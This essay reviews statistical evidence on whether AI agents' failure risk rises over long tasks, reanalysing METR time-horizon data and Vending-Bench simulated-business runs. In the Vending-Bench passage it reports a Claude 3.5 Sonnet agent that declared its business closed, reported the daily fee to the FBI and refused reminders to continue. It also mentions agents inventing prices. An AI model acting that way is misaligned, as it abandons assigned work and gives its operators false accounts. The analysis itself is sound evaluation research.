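METR's slope, β, gives a quick version of the same check. If β is above 1, only a rising hazard fits Zhao's Weibull frailty model. If β is 1 or less, which means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard could be constant or rising. The same model can have a β above 1 on one task set and below 1 on another. Zhao estimates β for GPT-5 at 1.11 on METR's older tasks and 0.79 on the expanded set, and for o3 at 1.07 and 0.90. Zhao gives no margins of error for these slopes, so the values above 1 are weak evidence of a rising hazard.

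The inferred direction of the hazard also depends on the choice of curve. A Weibull curve that matches GPT-5's older log-logistic curve in height and slope at the 50% point has a κ of about 0.80, so it would allow a constant or slightly falling hazard, whereas the log-logistic curve would allow neither. The two kinds of curve fit about equally well overall, so a conclusion about the hazard's direction should not rest on the analyst's preference for one of them.

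### How much the tasks differ

All this matters because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It never solved another third, and its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. Every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs. That share would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people and attempts were independent.

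Ord had already noted, in a footnote to his 2025 paper, that averaging over easier and harder tasks could make the hazard appear to fall. He moved this point into the main text of the web version but did not return to it in his February 2026 post, where he accepted Hamilton's result. The finding that every κ is below 1 does not rule out this explanation, because all the models attempted similar mixtures of tasks. Zhao also credits Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026) with an informal version of the argument. Mahendrakar holds that the constant-hazard and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends reporting how success rates vary from task to task over repeated attempts.

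In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimates how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, though he doesn't discuss hazards. His model gives each task a random difficulty around the average for its length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. The 50% horizon was the same in both cases, so the success rate falls much more gradually with task length for random tasks.

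The size of that gap is in dispute. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's own method is closer to the random-task version, yet gives much longer 80% horizons than Moss's. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The argument against Hamilton's inference depends only on tasks of equal length differing in difficulty, which both Kwa and Barry accepted.

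Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. When METR adjusted a Weibull fit for this noise, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 39% to 6 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 14 minutes. These changes imply that the shape parameter κ rose from about 0.50 to about 0.66. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but the result suggests that part of the apparent decline in hazard comes from imprecise timing.

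Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data to count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This allowed a steeper curve, so the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The implied β rose from about 0.6 to above 0.9. Much of the shallow slope therefore depends on occasional failures at short tasks, which are weak evidence of how an agent behaves late in a long run.

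The curve also bends in ways that ageing does not easily explain. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute, which is where one collection of tasks ends and another begins. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with human time and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, probably because METR's tasks in that range happen to be about equally hard. If the flat stretch reflected hazard instead, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth.

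The human κ of 0.37 is also hard to compare with the models' values, because each model has its own curve, while the human curve pools many people and so mixes abilities as well as tasks. This pooling alone could make κ lower for humans than for models, as Ord suggested in 2025. People may still recover from errors better than models, but the difference in κ is poor evidence that they do.

### What a κ below 1 can and cannot support

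A κ below 1 is still useful for forecasting. On tasks like METR's, agents succeed more often well beyond the 50% horizon than a constant hazard predicts, and fail more often on short tasks. If all we know about an agent is that its horizon is two hours, its success rate on eight-hour tasks is likely to be higher than the 6% in the earlier table, and its success rate on five-minute tasks may not be near-perfect. These forecasts assume that new tasks resemble the old ones, but they hold whatever the reason for the shallow curve. They are less reliable for the newest models, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours and calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

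The cause matters when deciding how to manage a run. Suppose an operator is considering whether to restart a long run with a clean context, keeping the work done so far. If the hazard falls as the agent learns the task, restarting loses some of that benefit. If each task has a constant hazard, restarting doesn't change the risk. If accumulated context raises the hazard, restarting should help. A κ of 0.6 is compatible with all three. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths, for instance by running agents repeatedly on the first quarter, the first half and the whole task, so that difficulty doesn't change with length.

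## Repeated runs of the same task

In METR's data, agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly, and whether those attempts agree with each other provides information about hazard. The success curve does not capture this information because it depends only on the average result.

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. If every attempt at every task has an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts succeed 50% of the time. The success curve is the same in both cases, so agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. This variation is the frailty that kept the curve from revealing the hazard within a task.

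Current agents often get the same result when they repeat a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 tasks based on business workflows. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.002% of tasks, but it did so on 46.89%. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) propose using this gap as a quick check for hidden differences between tasks. They recommend investigating a large gap before treating the runs as independent, because shared conditions can also make runs agree.

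Agreement alone doesn't reveal whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao's main idea is to combine it with the success curve.

### Two runs as one longer run

Zhao assumes that the hazard on every task has the same Weibull shape k, and that tasks differ only in a multiplier Z, which is larger for harder tasks. One run of a task of length t then succeeds with probability

exp{−Z(t/s)^k}

The quantity Z(t/s)^k is the total risk that builds up over the task. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this probability:

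exp{−2Z(t/s)^k}

Two runs together therefore carry twice the total risk of one. A single run of a longer task could carry the same risk. Since 2(t/s)^k equals (2^(1/k)·t/s)^k, that task would have to be 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every value of Z, so it is also true of the average over all tasks, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If S is the single-run success curve, then

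P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k)·t)

The analyst can measure both sides, which leaves k as the only unknown. There is no need to know how difficulty varies between tasks.

With a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task. If k = 2, doubling a task's length quadruples its total risk, so two runs of a one-hour task are only as risky as one run of a 1.41-hour task. The more steeply the hazard rises, the closer the two-run curve lies to the single-run curve.

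Zhao illustrates this with the curve S(t) = 1/{1 + (t/h)^0.8}, which on its own is compatible with any k of 0.8 or more. At t = h, one run succeeds half the time. Substituting 2^(1/k)·h for t gives the chance that two runs both succeed, 1/{1 + 2^(0.8/k)}:

| k | Length of the equally risky single run | Both runs succeed | The two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38h | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2h | 0.365 | 0.270 |
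| 2 | 1.41h | 0.431 | 0.138 |

A steeply rising hazard is much easier to detect than a slightly falling one. If an analyst knows the success curve exactly and has two runs of each task of length h, they need about 80 such tasks for an 80% chance of telling k = 2 from a constant hazard, and about 400 for k = 0.8. More runs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed, but METR's newer release has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

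The test also works without the Weibull form. If the hazard averaged from the start of a task never increases, doubling the task's length at most doubles its total risk. The chance that two runs at length t both succeed is then no higher than the chance that one run at length 2t succeeds. Zhao proves this for tasks whose hazard curves differ only by a multiplier. A higher two-run success rate would rule out a hazard that is constant or falls throughout the task, although the hazard could still fall during part of it.

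### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases. The older one has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so a result that appears in both has not been confirmed independently. For the newer release, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and switched evaluation software (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

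For each model, the procedure first fits METR's usual curve to the success rates. It then calculates the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. For example, six successes in eight runs give 15 successful pairs out of 28. Finally, it shifts the curve towards shorter tasks until it matches those shares on average. The size of the shift, in doublings of task length, estimates 1/k. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, below 1 that it rises, and above 1 that it falls.

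No model showed a falling hazard. In Zhao's formal evidence, no 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 across hundreds of combinations of models and analysis choices. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one. A small decline could easily go undetected in these data. Still, the repeated runs don't support the declining hazard that Hamilton inferred from the success curves.

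The evidence for a rising hazard comes mostly from what Zhao calls frontier models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. METR's runs come in batches, and runs in the same batch may share a technical fault that makes them agree. Zhao therefore also made estimates using only pairs of runs from different batches, treating a gap of more than an hour between start times as the start of a new batch. These cross-batch estimates of 1/k, with 95% intervals, were:

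| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

All five intervals in the older release lie below 1, as do three of the five in the newer one. Another five frontier models in the newer release had too few tasks with runs in different batches for an estimate. The estimates are imprecise. For example, GPT-5's interval in the older release corresponds to a k from about 1.9 to 8.

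The newer result depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. With all tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten frontier models had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten had an interval below 1. In the older release, the same restriction left three of five with intervals below 1.

Some of this change probably reflects a loss of data. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the newer release, so restricting the analysis to measured times removes most of the longest tasks. But the median 1/k across all eligible models in the newer release also changed, from 0.66 with all tasks to 0.78 with only measured times and 0.98 with only estimated times. Both subsets are closer to a constant hazard than the full set, so combining two different kinds of task may have created part of the apparent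 rise. The comparison is rough because fewer models had enough tasks with estimated times, and Zhao has not established the cause.

### How much weight the preprint can bear

The reanalysis is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Zhao reports having AI assistants do much of the mathematical derivation and write the code, and personally checking the proofs and results. The code is public. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no reply or replication. The empirical results need independent checking more than the identity does, because the identity is short enough to check by hand.

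An October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, comes closest to a check. It used the same data to estimate the task length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. Averaged over models, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.33 times this length in the older release and 2.39 times in the newer one. A constant hazard would make it four times this length, so by Zhao's identity these ratios imply a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría treats the ratios as a measure of reliability and draws no conclusion about hazard. Because they come from the same runs, they cannot rule out a flaw in the data.

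Zhao also tested whether the statistical model fits. If the identity holds, three successful runs at length t should be as likely as one at length 3^(1/k)·t, which gives a second estimate of k. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. Only one frontier model in the newer release failed this test. The statistical model is therefore wrong for some agents, though mostly weaker ones.

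The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of models and analyses. None of the frontier models is newer than February 2026. METR has since published more evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but the reanalysis doesn't include them.

### Runs that agree for other reasons

Agreement between runs measures differences between tasks only if nothing else makes the runs agree. Two runs might fail because of the same server fault, or give nearly the same answer because the model samples its words with little randomness. Such agreement makes the estimate of k too high. In one of Zhao's calculations, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37.

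Zhao tested whether runs in the same batch agreed more than runs in different batches. Over all models, the excess correlation was close to zero in both releases. However, the test would usually miss a modest excess, since in simulations it detected a true excess of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time.

In the newer release, bringing any frontier model's estimate to 1 would take a correlation of at least 0.26, and the test puts the excess below about 0.07. The test cannot rule out a large enough correlation in the older release, where the estimates would reach 1 with correlations between 0.57 and 0.77 and the interval for the excess runs from −0.43 to 0.82. The older result therefore relies on the cross-batch pairs, which remove dependence within a batch but not across batches.

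Batches can also differ in ways that nobody recorded. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet in two campaigns with the same configuration. Scores varied between repeats on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one campaign, and on 46.0% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 in the other. At the 25.3% rate, about 13 of 50 randomly chosen tasks would have varied, but 23 did. The 50 tasks may have been unusual, or conditions may have changed between the campaigns. If conditions changed, pooling pairs of runs from within each campaign would overstate how reliably runs agree.

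### Which tasks enter the comparison

The identity also requires the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. Otherwise, a two-run success rate at one hour and a single-run success rate at two hours come from different kinds of task, and the shift between the curves no longer measures k. In Zhao's examples, the true value of 1/k is 0.5, but a mix that changes with length produces an estimate of 0.70 in one case and 0.32 in another.

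There is some reason to expect the mix of tasks to change with task length. METR (2026) says in a note on the limitations of time horizons that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two. A short task may have to be unusually hard for its length to meet that standard, while a long task need not be.

Leaving out the shortest tasks made little difference. Without METR's collection of very short questions, the number of frontier intervals below 1 stayed at five of five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. Without any task under eight minutes, the counts were four of five and nine of ten. Those short questions alone therefore don't explain the rise, but the mix of tasks could still change among the longer ones.

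Selective reruns could also bias the estimate. A task needs at least two runs to enter the analysis, and METR did not run every task equally often. If its staff repeated long tasks more often when the tasks looked hard, the tasks in the analysis would have a different mix of difficulty at each length. Two hypothetical patterns of this kind raise the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 1 to 1.14 and 1.73, which would hide a rising hazard. Other patterns could have the opposite effect, and an analyst cannot tell from the outcomes alone which pattern occurred.

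For the same reason, discarding the tasks that every model solves or that no model solves would be a mistake. Discarding them raised 1/k from 1 to 1.69 in another of Zhao's examples. Zhao kept these tasks in the formal evidence because they help show how much difficulty varies.

### Errors in human times

Random errors in the recorded human times would make the curves look more spread out than they are, which would make 1/k too large and hide a rising hazard. Using METR's estimate of the noise, Zhao calculated that correcting for it would lower the median 1/k for frontier models from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer one.

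That correction assumes that the recorded times scatter around the true ones, which may not hold for expert estimates. If an expert assigns four hours to a group of tasks whose true times vary around four hours, the error doesn't bias the shift and the correction is too large. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the newer release's tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

Systematic errors in METR's task times could make the hazard appear to rise when it does not. The times leave out failed human attempts, so they can be too short for tasks that several people failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also suspects that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would further shorten the recorded times for those tasks, but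 could not test this without more data.

If these errors grow with task length, they compress the time scale. For example, if a tenfold difference in true length were recorded as an eightfold difference, a constant hazard would give an estimate of k = 1.11. Compression this mild could explain an estimate just above 1, but not GPT-5's estimate in the older release. A constant hazard would produce that estimate only if a tenfold difference were recorded as a twofold one.

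### Does k describe a run or a set of tasks?

Even if all these assumptions hold, a k above 1 shows only that total risk grows more than proportionally with the time a human takes to do the task. It implies that the hazard rises during a run only if a long task behaves like a short one continued (the prefix assumption), which cannot be tested with METR's data.

Another explanation is that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. Suppose a one-hour task takes the agent 10 steps and a two-hour task takes 40, perhaps because the longer task has more parts that have to work together. If each step has a 1% risk of failure, the agent completes about 90% of one-hour tasks and 67% of two-hour tasks. The cumulative hazard quadruples when human time doubles, so k = 2, even though the hazard per step stays constant throughout each run.

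This explanation is quite plausible, since METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models. Zhao accepts that the data fit both explanations and that further statistical analysis of the same data could not decide between them. Deciding would require runs of the same task at several lengths. Inserting errors into some of those runs would also help separate differences in difficulty from self-conditioning and recovery.

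The method also returns a high k when an agent's results hardly vary. If the agent always solves or never solves each task, both runs in a pair succeed exactly as often as a single run does, and the estimated k is infinite. But an agent might fail a task every time because it lacks knowledge it needs at the first step, which has nothing to do with the run's age. In METR's data, most sets of repeated runs either all succeed or all fail, so this effect could account for much of the apparent rise in hazard.

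The two readings have different practical consequences for an agent that works through 100 unrelated one-hour tickets in one session. If the hazard rises because the run is getting older, the agent should fail more often on later tickets. If k is high only because longer tasks are disproportionately hard, the agent should do as well on the last ticket as on the first.

Ageing and a constant hazard also predict different failure times. GPT-5's estimate in the older release implies a k of about 3.3. If this reflects ageing, then on a task that GPT-5 completes half the time, about 86% of its failures should occur in the second half of the work, compared with about 41% under a constant hazard. METR's data can't test this prediction because they record only whether each run passed or failed. A test would need logs showing when the first serious error occurred in each run.

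## Simulated businesses: did breakdowns follow a full context?

Simulated businesses come closer than METR's data to showing when an agent fails. An agent does one continuous job for months of simulated time, and its sales show roughly when it stopped doing that job. Every run also starts from the same position, so researchers don't need to compare short tasks with long ones. Vending-Bench, which introduced the best-known simulation, concludes that a full context does not cause the breakdowns.

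In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find wholesalers through a web search, order by email, wait a few days for delivery, and instruct a second agent to do the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from the prices, weather, day of the week and product variety.

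A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each tool use moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Each model had five runs, most of which used about 25 million tokens.

The harness kept only the most recent 30,000 tokens in context. The agent could also write to three kinds of external memory with no size limit: a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a searchable database. All nine models tested are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907. One person who played for five hours finished with $844, more than any of the other seven models averaged. But Sonnet and o3-mini each had at least one run in which they sold nothing.

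### The delivery that had not arrived

Most breakdowns started when an agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but many agents settled on some other explanation and acted on it.

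In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the agent made this mistake and also misread the rules as saying that the business failed after ten days without sales. By message 245 it had announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered every later reminder to continue by saying that the business no longer existed, and its last message, the 1,076th, was blank.

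An agent can fall into this trap with its first order, and many did. Four of the five Gemini 1.5 Flash runs failed within a few days without a sale, and three of the five GPT-4o mini runs failed early with hardly any sales. That looks more like a high initial hazard than wear-out. It could also be frailty, if something in the first few exchanges determines which runs go well.

Other runs lasted much longer before they went wrong. The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake about a delivery, but the agent was still working some 750 messages in. It then started writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not execute, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Its context window would have filled with these failed calls, which may have helped keep it writing calls the same way.

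Not every breakdown was permanent. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and more than 700 messages later it was still producing complaints instead of work. Around message 1,081 it noticed the date on an old delivery email, tried restocking again and went back to selling. An analyst could date this run's failure to message 245 or to its last sale, much later.

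### Nine averages and a correlation

To find out whether long input caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its memory became full. The figures are averages over each model's runs:

| Model | Day memory is full | Day sales stop | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
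| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

"Full" means the history had reached the 30,000-token cap. The models' context windows ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens, so a full history took up between 1.5% and 30% of the window, depending on the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent nears the end of its context window.

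The correlation between the two columns of days is 0.167, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence against input length as the sole explanation. With x for the day sales stop, y for the day memory is full, and bars for averages, the calculation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √{Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²}

For all nine models: 1,198.2 / √(8,499.6 × 6,070.9) ≈ 0.167

Without Gemini 2.0 Pro: 2,993 / √(7,752 × 1,761.9) ≈ 0.81

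One model therefore accounts for the low correlation. Dropping any one of the other eight instead leaves the correlation between about −0.08 and 0.19. The rank correlation, which is less affected by extreme values, is about 0.57 across all nine models.

The Gemini 2.0 Pro row is suspect because it probably rests on a single run. In the main results, the model's average net worth equals its lowest net worth to the cent ($273.70), and its average number of units sold equals its lowest number (118). Five separate runs would be very unlikely to come out identical. Still, choosing which model to drop after looking at the data can easily produce a misleading correlation, and the 0.81 is no more trustworthy than the 0.167. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75 for the 0.167 and from about 0.24 to 0.96 for the 0.81.

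### Why neither figure tests the hazard

Even if the correlation really were 0.81, it wouldn't show that a full memory makes an agent more likely to fail, because both columns depend on how quickly a model gets through simulated days. For example, two models might both fill their memory at message 500 and break down at message 1,000 for reasons unrelated to memory. If one uses 10 messages per simulated day and the other uses 40, the first fills its memory on day 50 and breaks down on day 100, while the second fills its memory on day 12.5 and breaks down on day 25. Among models that differed only in pace, the two columns would be perfectly correlated even if a full memory did no harm.

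The number of messages per simulated day varied widely between runs. Sonnet's shortest run took 1,076 messages to cover about 18 days, or about 60 a day, while o3-mini's longest run covered 222 days at about nine messages a day. Sonnet's run was therefore already fairly long when measured in messages, even though it covered few days.

A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because failure affects how fast the memory fills. An agent that gives up and skips from one morning to the next adds little text per day. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111, perhaps because it had little to record. If so, the row that lowers the correlation shows the effect of failure on context, not the effect of context on failure. Trouble can also fill the context faster. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money, and emailed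 him every day with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

The averages also hide differences between runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average of 15 days comes from four runs that failed almost at once and one that did well, so it isn't typical of any of them. In some runs, sales never stopped. The results list the human player's sales as stopping on day 67, after 100% of the session, which can only mean that the session ended while sales continued. If Backlund and Petersson treated the models' runs the same way, they counted censored runs as failures on their last day.

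They also conclude from these percentages that all models eventually stagnate on average. But one run with no sales and four that traded to the end would average 80%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82%. The average alone therefore cannot show whether most Sonnet runs gradually stopped selling or one run never made a sale.

### What the timing can rule out

For seven of the nine models, the average day on which sales stopped came after the average day on which the context window filled. The gap was 51 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34 days for o3-mini. A breakdown long after the window has filled cannot come from a context that is still growing. If context growth were the only cause of failure, the agents should have failed earlier, while the window was filling.

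But a long context can still do harm after it stops growing. Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.5% per simulated day while its window fills and 2% per day once the window is full. Runs that are still going when the window fills will last another 50 days on average, close to the gap between Sonnet's averages, even though the full window has quadrupled the daily risk. A moderate, constant hazard produces a long average delay between the cause and the failure.

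The timing also doesn't rule out forgetting, because if lost information mattered, we would expect failures after the memory filled. For three of the Gemini models, sales stopped on average within a week after that point. The traces are some evidence against forgetting, since the usual breakdown began when the agent misread a confirmation email that was only a few days old and probably still in the context window.

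Backlund and Petersson therefore claim more in their abstract and conclusion than their analysis supports. When they compare the dates, they say only that growing input length cannot be the sole explanation for the decline, which is reasonable. But in the abstract they write that the lack of a clear correlation suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", and in the conclusion they claim to have shown that a full context is not directly related to the breakdowns. Those broader claims would require evidence that neither a full window nor the loss of old history does any harm, and the comparison of dates provides no such evidence.

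### The memory-size variants

A smaller experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Backlund and Petersson changed only the size of the window, running GPT-4o mini five times each with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more history did worse.

The agent with the shortest window forgot the most and did best, which doesn't fit well with the idea that length is harmless or that forgetting is the main problem. The context limits were fixed in advance, so trouble during a run can't explain the result. Agents in all three groups used their external memory about equally often, so those with short windows don't seem to have made up for lost history by taking more notes.

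The result is still weak. Only two of the five runs with the standard 30,000-token window ended with more than the starting $500, so one or two lucky runs could easily change how the settings' averages rank. If every setting had a 40% chance of a good run, a given setting would beat another given setting by two or more good runs out of five about one time in six. GPT-4o mini was also a small, cheap model even in early 2025, and a model that handles long input better might have gained from the extra history. The 10,000-token agents declined too, so a short window did not prevent breakdowns.

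Two further variations suggest financial pressure didn't cause the agents to stop trading. With no daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than it did with the fee and tended to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day. With a starting balance of $2,500 instead of $500, it sold slightly more, but the runs varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

The size of the external memory probably didn't cause the breakdowns, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read any of them, so the number of summaries could not have confused it.

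### What a reanalysis of single runs would need

To test for wear-out in these data, an analyst would need the full log of each run and the reason it ended. For every step, the log should give the message number, the simulated date, the number of tokens the model received, the size of the external memory, and whether the harness had begun to drop history. The analyst would treat runs still trading at message 2,000 as censored.

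It would be better to date the failure from the agent's first instruction based on a false belief about a delivery than from the last sale, because a machine can keep selling old stock for days after the agent goes wrong. For this mistake, it would also make sense to measure age in deliveries, since the steps between them add little information about whether an agent that has handled ten deliveries correctly has become less likely to misread the eleventh.

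The main comparison would then be between runs of the same model at the same age. For example, it could test whether runs still working properly at message 600 fail more often over the next 100 messages if their context window is full. Runs of one model may fill their windows at similar points, so the GPT-4o mini variants, which have different context caps by design, would be the most useful data. Nine models with five runs each give at most 45 failures, enough to detect only a steep rise in failure hazard.

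With the logs, readers could also check how Backlund and Petersson determined when the memory was full. Their percentages imply that Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 124 days. If the messages were spread evenly over that time, day 51 would fall at around message 800. For the memory to reach its 30,000-token cap only then, messages would have to average fewer than 40 tokens. That seems too low for an agent that wrote business emails and a long summary every day. There may be a simple explanation, but all the dates for a full memory depend on it.

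The paper plots individual runs for only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and otherwise gives averages and log excerpts. Readers can estimate dates from those ten curves, but not the context length at each step.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs now labels the original benchmark as deprecated. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives each agent a simulated year instead of a fixed number of messages, and scores it on the money in its account at the end. Agents still start with $500 and owe the $2 fee, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days is eliminated. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can close, and customers can demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, during which a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output.

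Current models do far better than those of 2025. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs per model, with averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs observes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year. In the original benchmark, daily tool use dropped markedly in all models after about 120 days. Some of that drop came from runs ending, but o3-mini also did almost nothing for long spells.

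The published margins of error provide a rough check for runs that collapsed completely. If one run in five ends with nothing, the standard error of the average is at least a quarter of the average, however well the other four do. (With n runs, the minimum is 1/(n − 1) of the average.) None of the ten leading models has a margin that large. GPT-6 Astra's is 7% of its average, and the largest, Claude Opus 5's, is 19%. So probably none of them had a run that ended near zero, whether the margins are standard errors or standard deviations. This check would miss an agent that earned $10,000 and then stopped working in October, since an idle agent pays only $2 a day.

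Weaker models still fail. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, so most of its runs must have lost nearly all of the $500 they began with. Even the best models earn far less than the business could make. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. A model that earns a quarter of that has run the business poorly, but it hasn't broken down.

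How the new harness handles the history is less clear. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a language model's summary of Andon Labs' page, gives a context limit of 69,000 tokens with automatic trimming. The summary matches the page on the money, the fee and the number of messages, but a machine-written summary is weak evidence for the limit. If the limit is right, a model's output over the year would fill the window about 900 to 1,400 times, although the harness may discard some of that output, such as the model's reasoning. The leading agents would then have worked with a full window for most of the year, losing more and more of their history, without visibly getting worse.

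Forgetting still seems to cause errors. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, and it counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context or the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the price up. Agents that earn $10,000 or more evidently survive these errors, which cost a little money but don't end the run the way a false belief that the business has closed does.

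Better models may not explain the whole improvement. Andon Labs also changed the rules, the tools and probably the context window between the two versions, and the early models faced a trap involving the time of day at which goods arrived. Even so, the best current agents don't seem to mistake a delay for a disaster, as earlier ones did.

### Current models in other simulations

Strong models can still fail late in other simulations. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a company that starts with $1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol ended its best run with $11.31 million, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one of its runs, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 went bankrupt every time. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than $1 million.

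GPT-5.6 Sol is also fourth on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, with an average of $9,619. The margin around that average is too small for any run to have ended with nothing. So the same model can be dependable in one long simulation and go bankrupt in most runs of another. Both simulations last for months of simulated time, which suggests that length alone does not explain the difference.

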